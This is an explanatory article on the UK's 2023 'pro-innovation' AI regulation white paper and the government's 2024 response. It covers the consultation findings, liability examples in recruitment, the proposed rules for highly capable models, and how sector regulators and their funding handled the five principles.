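# The UK's 2023 white paper "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" and the government's 2024 response

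## What did the white paper propose, and why was there no new AI law?

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* is a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A white paper sets out a British government's proposed policy, often before legislation, and has no legal force. Michelle Donelan, DSIT's Secretary of State, presented the paper to Parliament on 29 March 2023 as Command Paper 815. In it, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government proposed to govern artificial intelligence through five principles, which existing regulators would apply using the powers they already had. The government did not plan to introduce an AI act or create an AI regulator, at least at first.

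British law already covered much of what AI systems do, although Parliament had written none of it specifically to regulate AI. A lender whose software offers worse terms to people of one race may breach the Equality Act 2010. Data protection law requires anyone who uses AI to handle personal data to do so fairly. Product safety rules apply to toys, medical devices and electrical goods containing AI, and consumer law controls some of the terms on which people buy AI products. Financial firms that use AI remain subject to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. No single regulator oversees all of these laws. DSIT's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), the costing that accompanied the white paper, counts at least 18 legal frameworks and more than 50 acts that bear on AI, based on an unpublished legal analysis.

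In July 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, then in charge of AI policy, set out an early version of the policy in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). It contained six principles and described existing law as a "patchwork" that was unclear in places, overlapping in others, uneven between sectors and had gaps. One example of the unevenness is that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can fine those who break it, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law, cannot issue fines. More than 130 organisations and individuals responded. Many wanted stronger central coordination, and some doubted that anyone could enforce principles with no statute behind them. The 2023 white paper proposed a set of central functions to address the first concern and a possible future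 duty on regulators to address the second.

A second influence came from the Treasury. Jeremy Hunt, the Chancellor, had asked Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, to look at how regulation could help new technologies. In February 2023, Vallance restated the request to Hunt as one for regulation that would attract investment and help UK businesses grow (Vallance, 2023, *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*). The resulting report on digital technologies, the UK Government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), identified more than ten regulators with a direct interest in the field, whose mandates often overlap and can contradict each other. Vallance thought Britain had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places to build foundational AI companies. He recommended that several regulators jointly run a sandbox, a supervised setting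 in which firms can test products under relaxed rules.

### The case against an AI act

The government's argument begins with firms' uncertainty about which of the many existing rules apply to a new AI product and which regulator will enforce them. DSIT gave the example of an imaginary insurer that wants to set premiums by algorithm and is subject to data protection, equality, consumer and financial law at once. It delays the launch because it cannot tell what compliance requires. Small firms suffer most because few can afford the lawyers, and nearly 99% of businesses in the digital sector employ fewer than 50 people. Most of this evidence is what companies told officials. More specifically, in interviews cited in the impact assessment, AI businesses regarded uncertainty about regulation, but not regulation itself, as a barrier to growth.

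Ministers did not want a single AI statute, even though it would be the obvious way to fix a patchwork of rules. They give their reasons in the rest of the argument.

The white paper argued that the risk of an AI system depends on how people use it. Software that spots superficial scratches on machinery is low-risk, even in a power station. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs different treatment from a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients. Rules for a whole technology or sector would therefore apply to harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. DSIT also wanted regulators to consider the benefits lost by not using AI, for instance in healthcare.

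Ministers thought that the risks of AI depend on the context in which it is used, and that sector regulators were best placed to judge that context. They argued that a new AI regulator with a remit across the economy would add confusion and clash with bodies that already knew their fields. The medicines regulator had published a plan for AI in medical devices in 2022, which gave this view some practical support. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic assessment, credits the sector-led approach with several novel initiatives but objects to the government's growing emphasis on innovation through weaker checks.

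Finally, on timing, Donelan wrote in her foreword that rushing to legislate would risk undue burdens on business, and DSIT cited Vallance's review as having "highlighted" that early regulation could stifle innovation. The review, whose purpose was to find regulation that helps growth, is more guarded. It reports "the industry view" that the greater risk lies in regulating too early. DSIT therefore presented the opinion of the firms facing regulation as something closer to an independent finding, though the firms may have been right. There was little other evidence, because no country's AI rules were mature enough for anyone to have evaluated them.

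The European Union was meanwhile drafting an AI Act that would write risk categories into law and attach duties to them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI, recruitment and the law*, systems used in employment are classed as high-risk and carry obligations on risk assessment, transparency and human oversight. The UK's 2022 policy paper had rejected a fixed central list like this, arguing that it would soon go out of date and would treat similar-looking uses alike even when their risks differed.

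Officials also estimated the costs of different approaches. The consultancy Frontier Economics had studied two scenarios for them, a central AI regulator and changes to sector regulation, and the impact assessment compared three options with doing nothing.

| Option | New legislation? | Monetised costs over ten years | Monetised benefits over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existing regulators, voluntary principles | No | £203m | £36m |
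| 2. Existing regulators with a duty to regard the principles, plus central functions | Yes | £387m | £36m |
| 3. A central AI regulator, with requirements on firms aligned to the EU's AI Act | Yes | £7,567m | £57m |

The table shows a very high cost for Option 3 but leaves out most of the benefits that regulation is meant to provide. The only benefit with a figure is the extra demand for AI products that greater public trust might bring. There is no figure for harm avoided, although officials judged that Option 3 would benefit consumers most. They also simply assumed that compliance under the two lighter options would cost each AI business a tenth of what it would cost under Option 3. They conceded that nobody could estimate the impacts accurately at that stage.

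In March 2023, the government had ruled out, for the time being, a law that placed new obligations on companies, but it had not ruled out all legislation. It provisionally favoured the second option, a much smaller act of Parliament addressed to regulators, though it proposed to start without one.

### What the framework contained

The framework had four elements: a description of AI, a focus on its uses, the five principles and the central functions.

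DSIT described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, because each creates a regulatory problem. "Adaptivity" means that a system learns patterns from data, often ones people cannot easily see, and can come to draw inferences its programmers did not foresee, which makes its results hard to explain. "Autonomy" means that some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. A system with both characteristics falls within the framework whatever technique it uses, and regulators could then write narrower definitions for their own fields. DSIT acknowledged that this approach gives less certainty than a single definition would, and promised to watch for divergence between regulators.

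The white paper could describe AI loosely because the description had no legal effect. Regulators would consider the outcomes AI was likely to produce in a particular application, and the government would not assign rules or risk levels to whole technologies or sectors. This approach suits a diagnostic tool better than a foundation model, which is trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The consultation that the UK Government (2023) opened the same day asked how to handle foundation models.

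The five principles build on a set from the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies. Each describes how AI should work and gives regulators something to do about it:

- Safety, security and robustness. Systems should function reliably and securely throughout their life, and those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks. Regulators should assess how likely AI is to endanger safety in their own field, give guidance on cyber security and privacy, and may need to require regular testing.
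- Appropriate transparency and explainability. The relevant people should be able to learn when, how and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand, as far as the risk warrants, how the system reaches decisions. Regulators should set expectations about what firms disclose: the system's purpose, its data, its logic and who answers for it.
- Fairness. AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. Regulators should work out what fairness means in their field and where it matters. For decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, they should consider making the operator justify the decision to the person affected.
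- Accountability and governance. Someone should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility. Regulators should determine who is accountable for compliance and give guidance on tools such as impact assessments, audits and records of key decisions.
- Contestability and redress. People should be able, "where appropriate", to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm. Regulators should make clear where to take a complaint and encourage firms to offer accessible routes of their own.

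The wording deliberately left regulators a lot of room. They could prioritise one principle over another when the two conflicted, as happens when a firm cannot check an algorithm for bias without collecting sensitive data about the people it assesses. The white paper was also softer on accountability than the 2022 version, which had said that legal liability must always rest with an identifiable person or company. By 2023 DSIT thought it too soon to decide who in a supply chain should be liable, and it proposed no change.

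Under the fifth principle, DSIT wrote that the non-statutory approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at ..." Someone harmed by an AI decision could therefore use only the claims the law already gave them.

The plan did not widen any regulator's remit, and DSIT warned in a footnote that a regulator could be challenged in court if it tried to enforce a principle beyond its legal powers. Another footnote gives legal services as an example of the resulting gap. Regulators in that sector oversee only six specific activities, so an AI system could write wills or contracts for the public without their oversight.

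The central functions were meant to find such gaps and keep the regulators consistent. A team inside government would monitor and evaluate the framework and help regulators interpret the principles coherently. It would also keep a register of AI risks across the economy, including unlikely but very severe ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. Its other tasks were to scan for new developments, support innovators through a sandbox, educate businesses and the public, and track how compatible the UK's rules were with those abroad. If a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, the team would propose a remedy, such as changing a remit. DSIT left open whether an independent body should eventually take over the work.

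### A duty that might never come

The government planned to introduce this in two stages. It would first issue the principles without legal force, ask regulators to apply them and watch the results. Then, "when parliamentary time allows", it expected to legislate to require regulators to have due regard to the principles. It would drop this requirement if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles effectively without it.

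The duty would have required regulators to consider the principles and be able to show that they had, but not to act on them. DSIT said a regulator could comply even if, after considering a principle, it decided in its expert judgement that its sector needed no measures. The duty itself would have placed no obligations on companies and given individuals no claims against them, though regulators might have used their existing powers to impose new requirements on companies.

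Even this light duty would have been useful. Some regulators had told the department that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles, and the duty would have given them one. It would also have made the principles harder to ignore, because regulators would have had to show their reasoning.

The conditions for moving to the second stage were vague. The white paper gave no date beyond "when parliamentary time allows". The decision to drop the duty depended on monitoring by a central team that did not yet exist, using measures that DSIT planned to propose six to twelve months after publication. The first evaluation report was due at least a year after publication, and until then nobody outside government had an agreed test for whether the voluntary stage had worked.

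### The example of Good AI Recruitment Limited

To illustrate the scheme, DSIT invented a company called Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software automatically shortlists candidates from their application forms. Such software may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired in the past. According to an independent report on this technology published by the UK Government, applicants and employees bear most of the direct risk, while recruiters and employers get many of the benefits.

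In DSIT's account, the government would support and encourage the EHRC and the ICO to work with the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, which polices recruitment agencies, on joint guidance. The guidance could set out what information the firm should provide about its system, how to check its suppliers, for example through due diligence or an impact assessment, and how to detect, reduce and monitor bias. It could also suggest ways for candidates to challenge a result. The firm might also use technical standards on transparency and bias. All of these steps are optional. The regulators do not have to write the guidance, and the firm's binding obligations would still come from existing law.

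The UK Government published similar guidance a year later, in *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024). This was the government's own document, though, with contributions from the ICO and the EHRC, and it does not list the employment agency inspectorate as a contributor.

Suppose the software rejects an applicant and no person looks at her form. Under data protection law in 2023, she had a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on her. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that automated screening without human oversight falls within that restriction unless an exception applies, such as the decision being necessary for entering into a contract. Recruiters must also assess the privacy risks before they use an AI tool and are expected to see that candidates know how their data is used, according to Cloisters'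 *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*. If the recruiter had failed in any of this, she could complain to the ICO. If she believed the software had marked her down for her sex, race, disability or another protected characteristic, she could bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act.

Each of these routes requires her to know or show something she probably cannot see. DSIT's own impact assessment says that people who do not know AI is involved cannot effectively use their rights over automated decisions, and that there is no mechanism for checking whether Equality Act rights are being met when a system is opaque. Personnel Today, a trade magazine, predicts the same problem with evidence in employment cases, where the outcome often depends on whether someone can explain a decision.

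Good guidance on transparency would help her, provided the firm followed it and recognised that it was making automated decisions. The ICO looked into this between March 2025 and January 2026, and published its findings in March 2026 with draft guidance of its own (DLA Piper, 2026). It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. An article published by the legal directory Chambers adds that employers do not realise they are doing so.

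## What did the consultation find, and what did the government decide in February 2024?

DSIT consulted the public on the white paper for 12 weeks, ending on 21 June 2023. It asked 33 questions and received 409 written responses. Officials also heard from 364 people by other means, 278 of them at 19 roundtables. The government published its response, Command Paper 1019, on 6 February 2024, and Donelan (2024) announced it to Parliament in a written statement that day. Ministers kept almost all of the 2023 scheme. They also argued for binding rules on the few companies that build the most capable AI models, and listed conditions to meet before making any.

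### Who replied

On the consultation's official page, *AI regulation* (2023), the UK Government invited responses from anyone with an interest, so the respondents selected themselves. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted 359 submissions after removing duplicates, blank forms and spam. The largest group, with 132, combined industry, business, trade unions and trade associations. DSIT calls this group the majority, but it made up 37% of the total, or 47% with the 37 small and medium-sized firms that officials counted separately. Another 63 replies came from individuals, 39 from universities, think tanks and other research bodies, 28 from charities and campaign groups, and 23 from regulators.

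The reported proportions are based on even fewer replies. Officials read 84 emailed submissions for their arguments but left them out of the counts because those submissions did not follow the questions. Each figure is therefore based on at most 275 submissions, and not everyone answered every question.

DSIT described the responses in words and published no exact percentages. "Over half" means more than 50%, "most" means a substantial majority and "some" means between a tenth and a fifth. Officials did not always use these terms consistently. They wrote in the main text that "most" respondents backed a statutory duty on regulators, but used "over half" in the question-by-question annex.

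The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also reworded six of the questions, including the first. The Publishers Association's *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* (2023), a trade body's reply, reproduces the first question as whether making organisations disclose their use of AI would "adequately ensure transparency". On 4 July, after the consultation had closed, DSIT corrected the white paper to ask only whether disclosure would "improve transparency". It later printed the new wording above the results. The results probably don't overstate agreement with the new wording, since anyone who thought disclosure adequate would presumably also have thought it an improvement. They may understate it, because some of those who disagreed with the first version might have agreed with the second.

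A sample like this cannot show what the public or British business thinks, and DSIT acknowledged that it might not represent public opinion. Several creative-industry organisations sent identical or very similar replies about copyright, and officials treated each as a separate response. An organised campaign can therefore change the percentage of responses supporting a view without adding any information. The replies are better evidence of where the scheme might fail, because a respondent can point out a real gap in the law without being typical. For instance, two regulators reported that the scope of their powers over AI was unclear.

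### What the respondents thought

The table sets the main results beside what the government then did. "Compute" is the amount of computation that goes into training a model.

| Proposition | Respondents' view | Government's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The principles will cover AI's risks "when implemented effectively" | Over half agreed | Kept them unchanged |
| A duty to have due regard to the principles would strengthen regulators' mandates | Over half agreed | Put the duty off |
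| Current routes to redress are adequate | Over half disagreed | Created no new route |
| Existing law will allocate responsibility for AI fairly and effectively | Most disagreed or were neutral | Kept studying the problem, starting with the most capable models |
| The approach strikes the right balance between innovation, known risks and future-proofing | Half agreed, over a third disagreed | Kept the approach |
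| Regulators should apply the principles and government should oversee the scheme | Nearly all agreed | Kept this division of work |
| A pooled team of AI experts is the best way to fill gaps in regulators' skills | Over three quarters agreed | Replaced the pool with a £10 million fund |
| Measuring compute could help to govern foundation models | Half thought it an inadequate proxy, nearly half somewhat agreed | Proposed using it alongside capability tests |

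The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology summarised the responses as "strong support from stakeholders across society". That fairly describes views on leaving the work to existing regulators and on the central functions, which nearly all respondents also liked, but it overstates support for the other proposals.

When the government asked whether the five principles would cover the risks, it told respondents to assume that regulators would implement them effectively, which many respondents doubted. Someone who expected the voluntary scheme to fail could therefore still agree. Those who disagreed tended to mention enforcement, the lack of statutory backing or regulators' readiness. The answers show that most respondents thought the list of principles was about right, but they are much weaker evidence of whether respondents thought principles without legal force would be enough.

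The worst result for the government concerned legal responsibility, because the whole plan relied on existing law. The main text reports that a majority disagreed that existing law would allocate responsibility fairly and effectively. The annex makes a weaker claim, because it groups together respondents who disagreed and those who had no view. It records only "some" respondents as agreeing, and only "somewhat". On redress, respondents said that people often cannot tell when AI has harmed them, and that going to court costs too much. Participants at the roundtables on public trust strongly supported an AI ombudsman, who could make good legal advice easier to get.

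Sixty-four people and organisations also commented on the impact assessment. More than half disagreed that the government's rationale comprehensively covered current and future harms.

In the government's defence, most respondents found fault with the existing law but did not agree on what should replace it. Around a third wanted further targeted statutory measures, such as wider investigatory powers for regulators. Some wanted a single AI regulator, and others wanted a lead regulator chosen from the existing ones. Respondents also disagreed about who in the supply chain should be liable. At the industry roundtables, participants were divided over whether licensing foundation models would make developers more responsible or simply protect the biggest companies from competition.

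### What ministers kept, dropped and put off

The government did not change the wording of the principles. Many respondents had asked it to include human rights more explicitly, and smaller numbers wanted to add sustainability, data quality or the effects of AI on democracy. DSIT replied that the principles did not need to repeat Britain's commitments to democracy, human rights and sustainability, because these are partly enshrined in laws that regulators must already follow. Avoiding duplication is reasonable, but the same argument would also count against the fairness principle, since equality and data protection law already require fairness in many settings.

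Ministers said they "anticipate introducing" the duty after a voluntary period, as they had in 2023, but they also promised to evaluate whether it was necessary, because working without a statute offered "critical adaptability" while the scheme was new. Their decision would depend partly on a review of gaps in regulators' powers and partly on the strategic updates that selected regulators were to publish by 30 April 2024. Some respondents had supported this order of events and warned that a rushed duty could disrupt regulation and innovation. Others complained that nobody knew the timetable or the end goal, and the response did not include a date.

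Ministers changed some of the practical support. They dropped the pooled team of experts, despite its popularity, because regulators said they needed tools and skills within their own fields, and help that respected their independence. Respondents also strongly supported the white paper's promised regulatory sandbox. The government instead funded a pilot advisory service from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications regulators. The service would help firms understand the rules but not give them a supervised place to test products.

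The only new transparency requirement was for government departments, which would have to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a format in which public bodies publish how and why they use algorithms in making decisions. The Intellectual Property Office had brought rights holders and AI developers together to write a voluntary code on copyright, but DSIT admitted that the group would not be able to agree one. Ministers promised further talks and said they would explore ways for rights holders to learn whether developers had trained models on their work.

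### Why foundation models changed the argument

The 2023 white paper had proposed judging foundation models, like other AI, by how they were used. DSIT conceded that large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, but thought specific action premature and left monitoring of the technology to the central functions.

In November 2023, three months before its response, the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit and set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Before the summit, Donelan asked seven leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and all did. The Institute is not a regulator, and its early access to models depended on companies' pledges.

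In the 2024 response, DSIT still thought it better to regulate uses for the large majority of AI systems. But it gave two reasons why this might fail for "highly capable general-purpose AI", its term for foundation models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

First, a flaw in one model can affect many systems built on it. If a hospital and a recruiter both rely on systems built on the same biased model, both may discriminate, and the health and employment regulators would each see only their own part of the problem. Second, existing rules mostly apply to the organisation that uses the AI, which may be unable to find or fix a fault in the underlying model. The developer is better placed to do so but has the least clear legal responsibilities. DSIT acknowledged that some regulators can act against developers. The ICO can do so over personal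 data, for example, and competition and consumer law can apply to developers as well as to the firms that use their models. But DSIT was concerned that these powers, even together, do not establish responsibility for the model as a whole.

DSIT also doubted that voluntary promises would hold indefinitely. Companies were competing hard to release more capable models, their commercial incentives might not match the public good, and a larger number of developers would be harder to govern by agreement. DSIT concluded that every country would eventually want some mandatory measures. The day after publication, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British institute that researches data and AI, credited the government with strengthening its "initially light-touch approach" in response to these systems.

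### Count Your Pennies Ltd

DSIT illustrated the liability problem with another invented recruitment case, with a longer supply chain. Count Your Pennies Ltd, an accountancy firm, buys an off-the-shelf tool that shortlists job applicants. Quantum Talent Technologies, a British company, developed the tool using a powerful foundation model that a company outside the UK had trained on biased historical employment data.

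The tool rejects Ms Smith, who is clearly suitable for the job. She asks why, gets an unsatisfactory answer from the recruiting manager and brings a discrimination claim. The investigation finds that the tool discriminates, which raises the question of who is liable.

- Count Your Pennies probably is. Equality law usually places responsibility on the last firm in the chain, here the one that used the tool to choose staff. The ICO could also act against it if it had failed to process Ms Smith's personal data fairly and lawfully.
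- Quantum might be, in limited circumstances. It could be liable under equality law if it had acted as the accountancy firm's agent, or if it had agreed by contract to comply with that law. A negligence claim might also succeed if Quantum owed a duty of care and its breach caused foreseeable damage.
- The foundation model's developer is the hardest to reach. Equality law has difficulty reaching anyone but the final user, and some British laws apply only to companies based in the UK.

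Ms Smith may therefore win, but the judgment would be against the firm that knew least about the fault. The developer that trained the model on biased data would have little legal reason to change it. An accountancy firm that understood this risk might not buy AI tools at all, which is why DSIT presented the case as an example of barriers to adoption. DSIT's general view was that whoever can best reduce the risk should be responsible for it.

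It is less obvious who that is than the example suggests. DSIT stipulated that the fault began with the foundation model, but Quantum knew it was selling a recruitment tool and could have tested its shortlists for bias first. Some respondents argued that foundation model developers cannot see the risks in each downstream use, while others thought them best placed to act. The binding rules that DSIT went on to discuss might not help in a case like this, because they would cover only the most advanced models, and a shortlisting tool built on an older model can also discriminate. The rules would also have to apply to companies abroad, a question that DSIT said it would keep under assessment. The example supports sharing liability along the whole supply chain, which the government was still studying, more than it supports special rules for developers of the most advanced models.

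### What binding rules might look like

To determine which developers any new rules would cover, DSIT proposed thresholds that the government could adjust quickly, based on forecasts of a model's capabilities. The forecasts would combine training compute with benchmarks of the model's capabilities in particular areas of risk.

Capability and compute each make up for a weakness in the other as a measure. Capability is what matters, but developers do not always know what a model can do until they test it, and some safeguards may need to be in place before then. Developers can estimate compute in advance, but it is only a rough guide to capability, and many respondents expected any compute threshold to go out of date quickly. DSIT itself expected more efficient algorithms, which would let later developers reach the same capability with less compute and so fall below a fixed threshold. DSIT thought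 the two measures together predicted capabilities "reasonably well" for the time being, though it might need a range of thresholds. It did not propose any numbers.

Models with advanced abilities in one field, such as biology, would fall outside these first proposals. DSIT thought an existing regulator was more likely to be able to deal with a specialised model, but it did not rule out extending new duties to the developers of such models later.

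The obligations were also at an early stage. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks, meet corporate governance standards, or act against misuse and unfair bias before or after training. DSIT was exploring stronger measures that respondents had suggested, including model licences and permits to put models on the market. It had not decided who would enforce any of this or what new powers they would need. It was also undecided about open release, where a developer makes a model available for others to download and adapt. DSIT thought that openness had been good for innovation and accountability overall, but that developers should thoroughly assess the risks of powerful and potentially dangerous systems before releasing them.

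### The conditions for legislating

DSIT wrote that every country would need to legislate "once understanding of risk has matured". Rules that came too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. It then set out when the government would consider acting. Ministers would have to conclude that:

1. existing mitigations were no longer adequate;
2. they had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
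3. they could not be confident enough that all the relevant parties would implement voluntary measures effectively;
4. existing legal powers could not effectively mitigate the risks;
5. they could make measures mandatory in a way that significantly reduced risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

DSIT's own analysis suggested that the fourth condition was already close to being met, since elsewhere in the response it judged that existing law probably did too little to make the developers of these systems reduce the risks. The third condition might also be easy to meet, because a single important company ignoring its promises could be enough.

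The second and fifth conditions are harder to satisfy because they depend on ministers' confidence in a law that nobody had yet designed. A government could lack that confidence for years. DSIT set no date or measure of success, and appointed no outside judge of whether the conditions had been met.

There is a sensible case for this caution, since a badly aimed law might burden developers for years while doing little about the dangers that turned out to matter. The government admitted in 2024 that it did not fully understand what the most powerful systems could do. But companies held much of the missing knowledge and were sharing it voluntarily. A law that only required them to report on their most powerful models could have helped ministers learn enough to decide on other rules. DSIT noted that the United States was beginning to explore such requirements, but it made any UK transparency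 rules subject to the same five conditions as every other binding measure.

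## What have regulators done with the principles and the money?

In February 2024 the government gave regulators voluntary guidance on the five principles, asked them to publish their plans for AI, and announced a £10 million fund to build their skills. It gave them no new powers. The regulators mostly replied by matching the principles to laws they already enforced. Their actions since then have depended more on those laws and their own budgets than on the principles.

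### What regulators received

The UK government published its guidance for regulators, *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024), on the same day as the consultation response. The guidance listed points for regulators to consider when writing their own tools and guidance, and let them decide how to take account of the principles. Officials added that parts of it might not suit "technology agnostic" regulators, meaning those whose rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. That exception could apply widely, since the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes itself as technology agnostic and Ofcom, the communications regulator, takes much the same approach. Officials planned to refine the guidance by summer 2024 and then develop joint tools for use across regulators' remits, according to the consultancy PwC (2024).

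Ministers also wrote to 13 regulators asking for a strategic update by 30 April. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology encouraged each of them to cover four things:

- the steps it was taking in line with the white paper;
- the AI risks in its field and what it was doing about them;
- its present ability to deal with AI, compared with what it needed;
- its plans for the next 12 months.

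Regulators could choose the form and content of their AI plans. The UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI*, published on 1 May 2024, lists plans from 13 regulators: the Bank of England, the FCA, Ofcom, the ICO, the EHRC, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and the regulators for competition, workplace safety, legal services, nuclear power, energy, schools and exams. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, part of the business department, had also been asked for an update but was not on the list that day. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, called the plans a "litmus test" of whether the government could deliver its framework.

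### Fitting the principles to existing law

The ICO had an easy task because data protection law is also built on principles. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, it matched each of the white paper's five principles to an existing data protection principle and claimed "active experience of implementing the aims and objectives" of the paper. *The UK ICO Publishes Its Strategy on AI Governance* (2024), by the law firm Skadden, calls the ICO pragmatic for wanting companies to reduce risks without insisting that they eliminate them, but finds that questions about how AI can comply with privacy law remain unanswered.

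The FCA's *AI Update* works through its rulebook one principle at a time. The table gives the main matches.

| Principle | Existing FCA rules | What they mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Firms must manage their risks, and many must keep important services running through severe but plausible disruption | The rules cover AI that supports an important service |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Firms must deal openly with retail customers and meet their information needs | No rule deals specifically with AI |
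| Fairness | The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act in good faith and avoid foreseeable harm | A firm whose AI amplifies bias may be in breach, unless it can objectively justify the difference in outcomes |
| Accountability and governance | Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the business they are responsible for | In banks, insurers and some other firms, every use of AI falls within a senior manager's responsibilities |
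| Contestability and redress | Firms must handle complaints fairly and promptly, and a dissatisfied customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service | A customer can complain about an AI decision to refuse a service |

The last row matters most to the person affected by a decision. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm can take the case to an independent ombudsman for free and may win compensation. Ms Smith, the rejected job applicant in the government's 2024 example, had to bring a discrimination claim. Parliament has not provided an ombudsman for cases like hers, although the same principle of redress applies.

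The FCA acknowledged that its framework "does not specifically address the transparency or explainability of AI systems", so it relies on general consumer rules and data protection law. It had considered requiring firms to appoint a senior manager for AI, but respondents to an earlier discussion paper thought existing arrangements were enough, and the update does not propose the change.

The FCA had a partial answer to DSIT's worry about a single flawed foundation model with many users. Financial regulators were then consulting on rules for "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could threaten confidence in the financial system. The FCA thought these rules could apply to the provider of an AI model that many financial firms shared, including when the problem was biased data. But the Treasury would first have to designate the provider, and the rules would not help a hospital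 or a recruiter using the same model.

Ofcom (2024) called the principles a "useful lens" and compared them with its aims for the Online Safety Act 2023. The act requires online services to assess the risk of users encountering illegal or harmful content, including risks from AI, and to take proportionate measures against it. Ofcom can also order telecoms companies to block numbers used for fraud, including for scam calls that use a cloned voice.

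The MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) explains that the agency already had a legal duty to ensure that medical devices meet standards of safety, quality and effectiveness. The MHRA aligned its approach with the five principles but confirmed that the 2002 regulations still applied, and that AI used as a medical device had to comply with them throughout its life (techUK's *MHRA publishes its strategic approach to artificial intelligence* (2024)).

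Of these five, only the EHRC raised a basic objection. It broadly supported working from principles and saw fairness as the one closest to its own job. But according to Whittaker, in *Regulating AI*, it complained in 2023 that the white paper tied only fairness to human rights and left out the equality duty that regulators themselves must meet. In April 2024 it still thought the principles put too little emphasis on equality and human rights.

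Matching existing rules to the principles probably doesn't show very much, because the principles are so broad that almost any rule requiring careful or honest conduct will fit one of them. Firms learn mostly that the old rules still apply. The law firm BCLP complained that the FCA's update "fails to materially advance our practical understanding" of its approach. The exercise was more useful where the match failed, as it did on explainability, because it showed ministers that no specific rule supported the principle.

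### Who had the staff

The updates also showed how unequal the regulators were in technical capacity. Ofcom had over 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI, and some had built AI tools. The FCA had recruited more than 75 data scientists and was already using machine learning to find scam websites. It issued 1,882 warnings about firms in 2022, up from 1,410 in 2021, although it received fewer reports.

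DSIT asked regulators to compare their current capability with what they needed. Ofcom and the FCA described their current capability at length but did not quantify what they needed, so their updates are of limited help in deciding how much money regulators should get.

The EHRC said much more directly that it would need more resources to take on the principles alongside its existing work and that "as yet, government has not provided any". It would take account of them in its planned enforcement and advice, but anything more would mean moving money from other work, so it had no plans to write dedicated guidance on the principles during its current strategic plan (Smulian, in *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*). The white paper's recruitment example had relied on the EHRC to help write joint guidance.

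### The £10 million

In February 2024, the UK government announced "over £100 million" to support regulators and advance AI research and innovation in *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. Regulators' share was £10 million, less than a tenth of the total. Most of the money was for research. Nine new research hubs accounted for £80 million, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced another £19 million for 21 projects on trustworthy AI and £9 million for a research partnership with the United States.

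DSIT wanted regulators to use the fund for research and practical tools, preferably ones they could share. It did not divide the money between them at the time, but said it would look for the most promising uses over the coming months. It also promised to link regulators with publicly funded AI researchers and to explore more flexible pay for specialists.

The £10 million fund, split equally among the 13 regulators that replied, comes to about £770,000 each. The EHRC's budget has been frozen at £17.1 million a year since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 was equivalent to a 35% cut (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). Reversing that cut would take roughly £9 million a year, so the whole fund would have restored this one regulator's budget for about a year. The comparison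 is a little unfair, since the EHRC does a great deal besides AI and DSIT never meant the fund to cover running costs. But the EHRC lacked money for running costs, and a shared software tool is not much use to a regulator that cannot pay anyone to investigate what it finds.

More money followed in September 2025, under the Labour government elected in July 2024. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* announced £2.7 million to develop regulators' AI capability and gave three examples. The energy regulator, Ofgem, would build an AI tool to speed up approvals for clean energy infrastructure, the Civil Aviation Authority would use AI to analyse accident reports and help bring drones into use, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation would help its industry manage hazardous waste with AI. The first two projects fund regulators' own use of AI and the third helps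 an industry adopt it, whereas the 2024 fund was also meant to help regulators deal with the risks of other people's AI.

Stephenson told the committee in 2026 that resources were still the greatest hurdle. Witnesses from the EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom thought that the law on AI discrimination was largely in place, but that much enforcement was reactive because regulators lacked capacity. Regulators have an interest in asking for bigger budgets, but the EHRC had also told ministers in 2024 exactly what it would leave undone without one.

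### What regulators did next

Ofcom has taken the most forceful action of the five. It was the first national regulator to open a formal investigation into Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, over sexualised imagery (Ofcom (2026)). It also worked with the government's AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to update the industry on cyber risks, after Anthropic's preview of its Claude Mythos model caused widespread concern. It tested how far people could remove common watermarks from images, and used its work on deepfakes to draft a code on fraudulent advertising.

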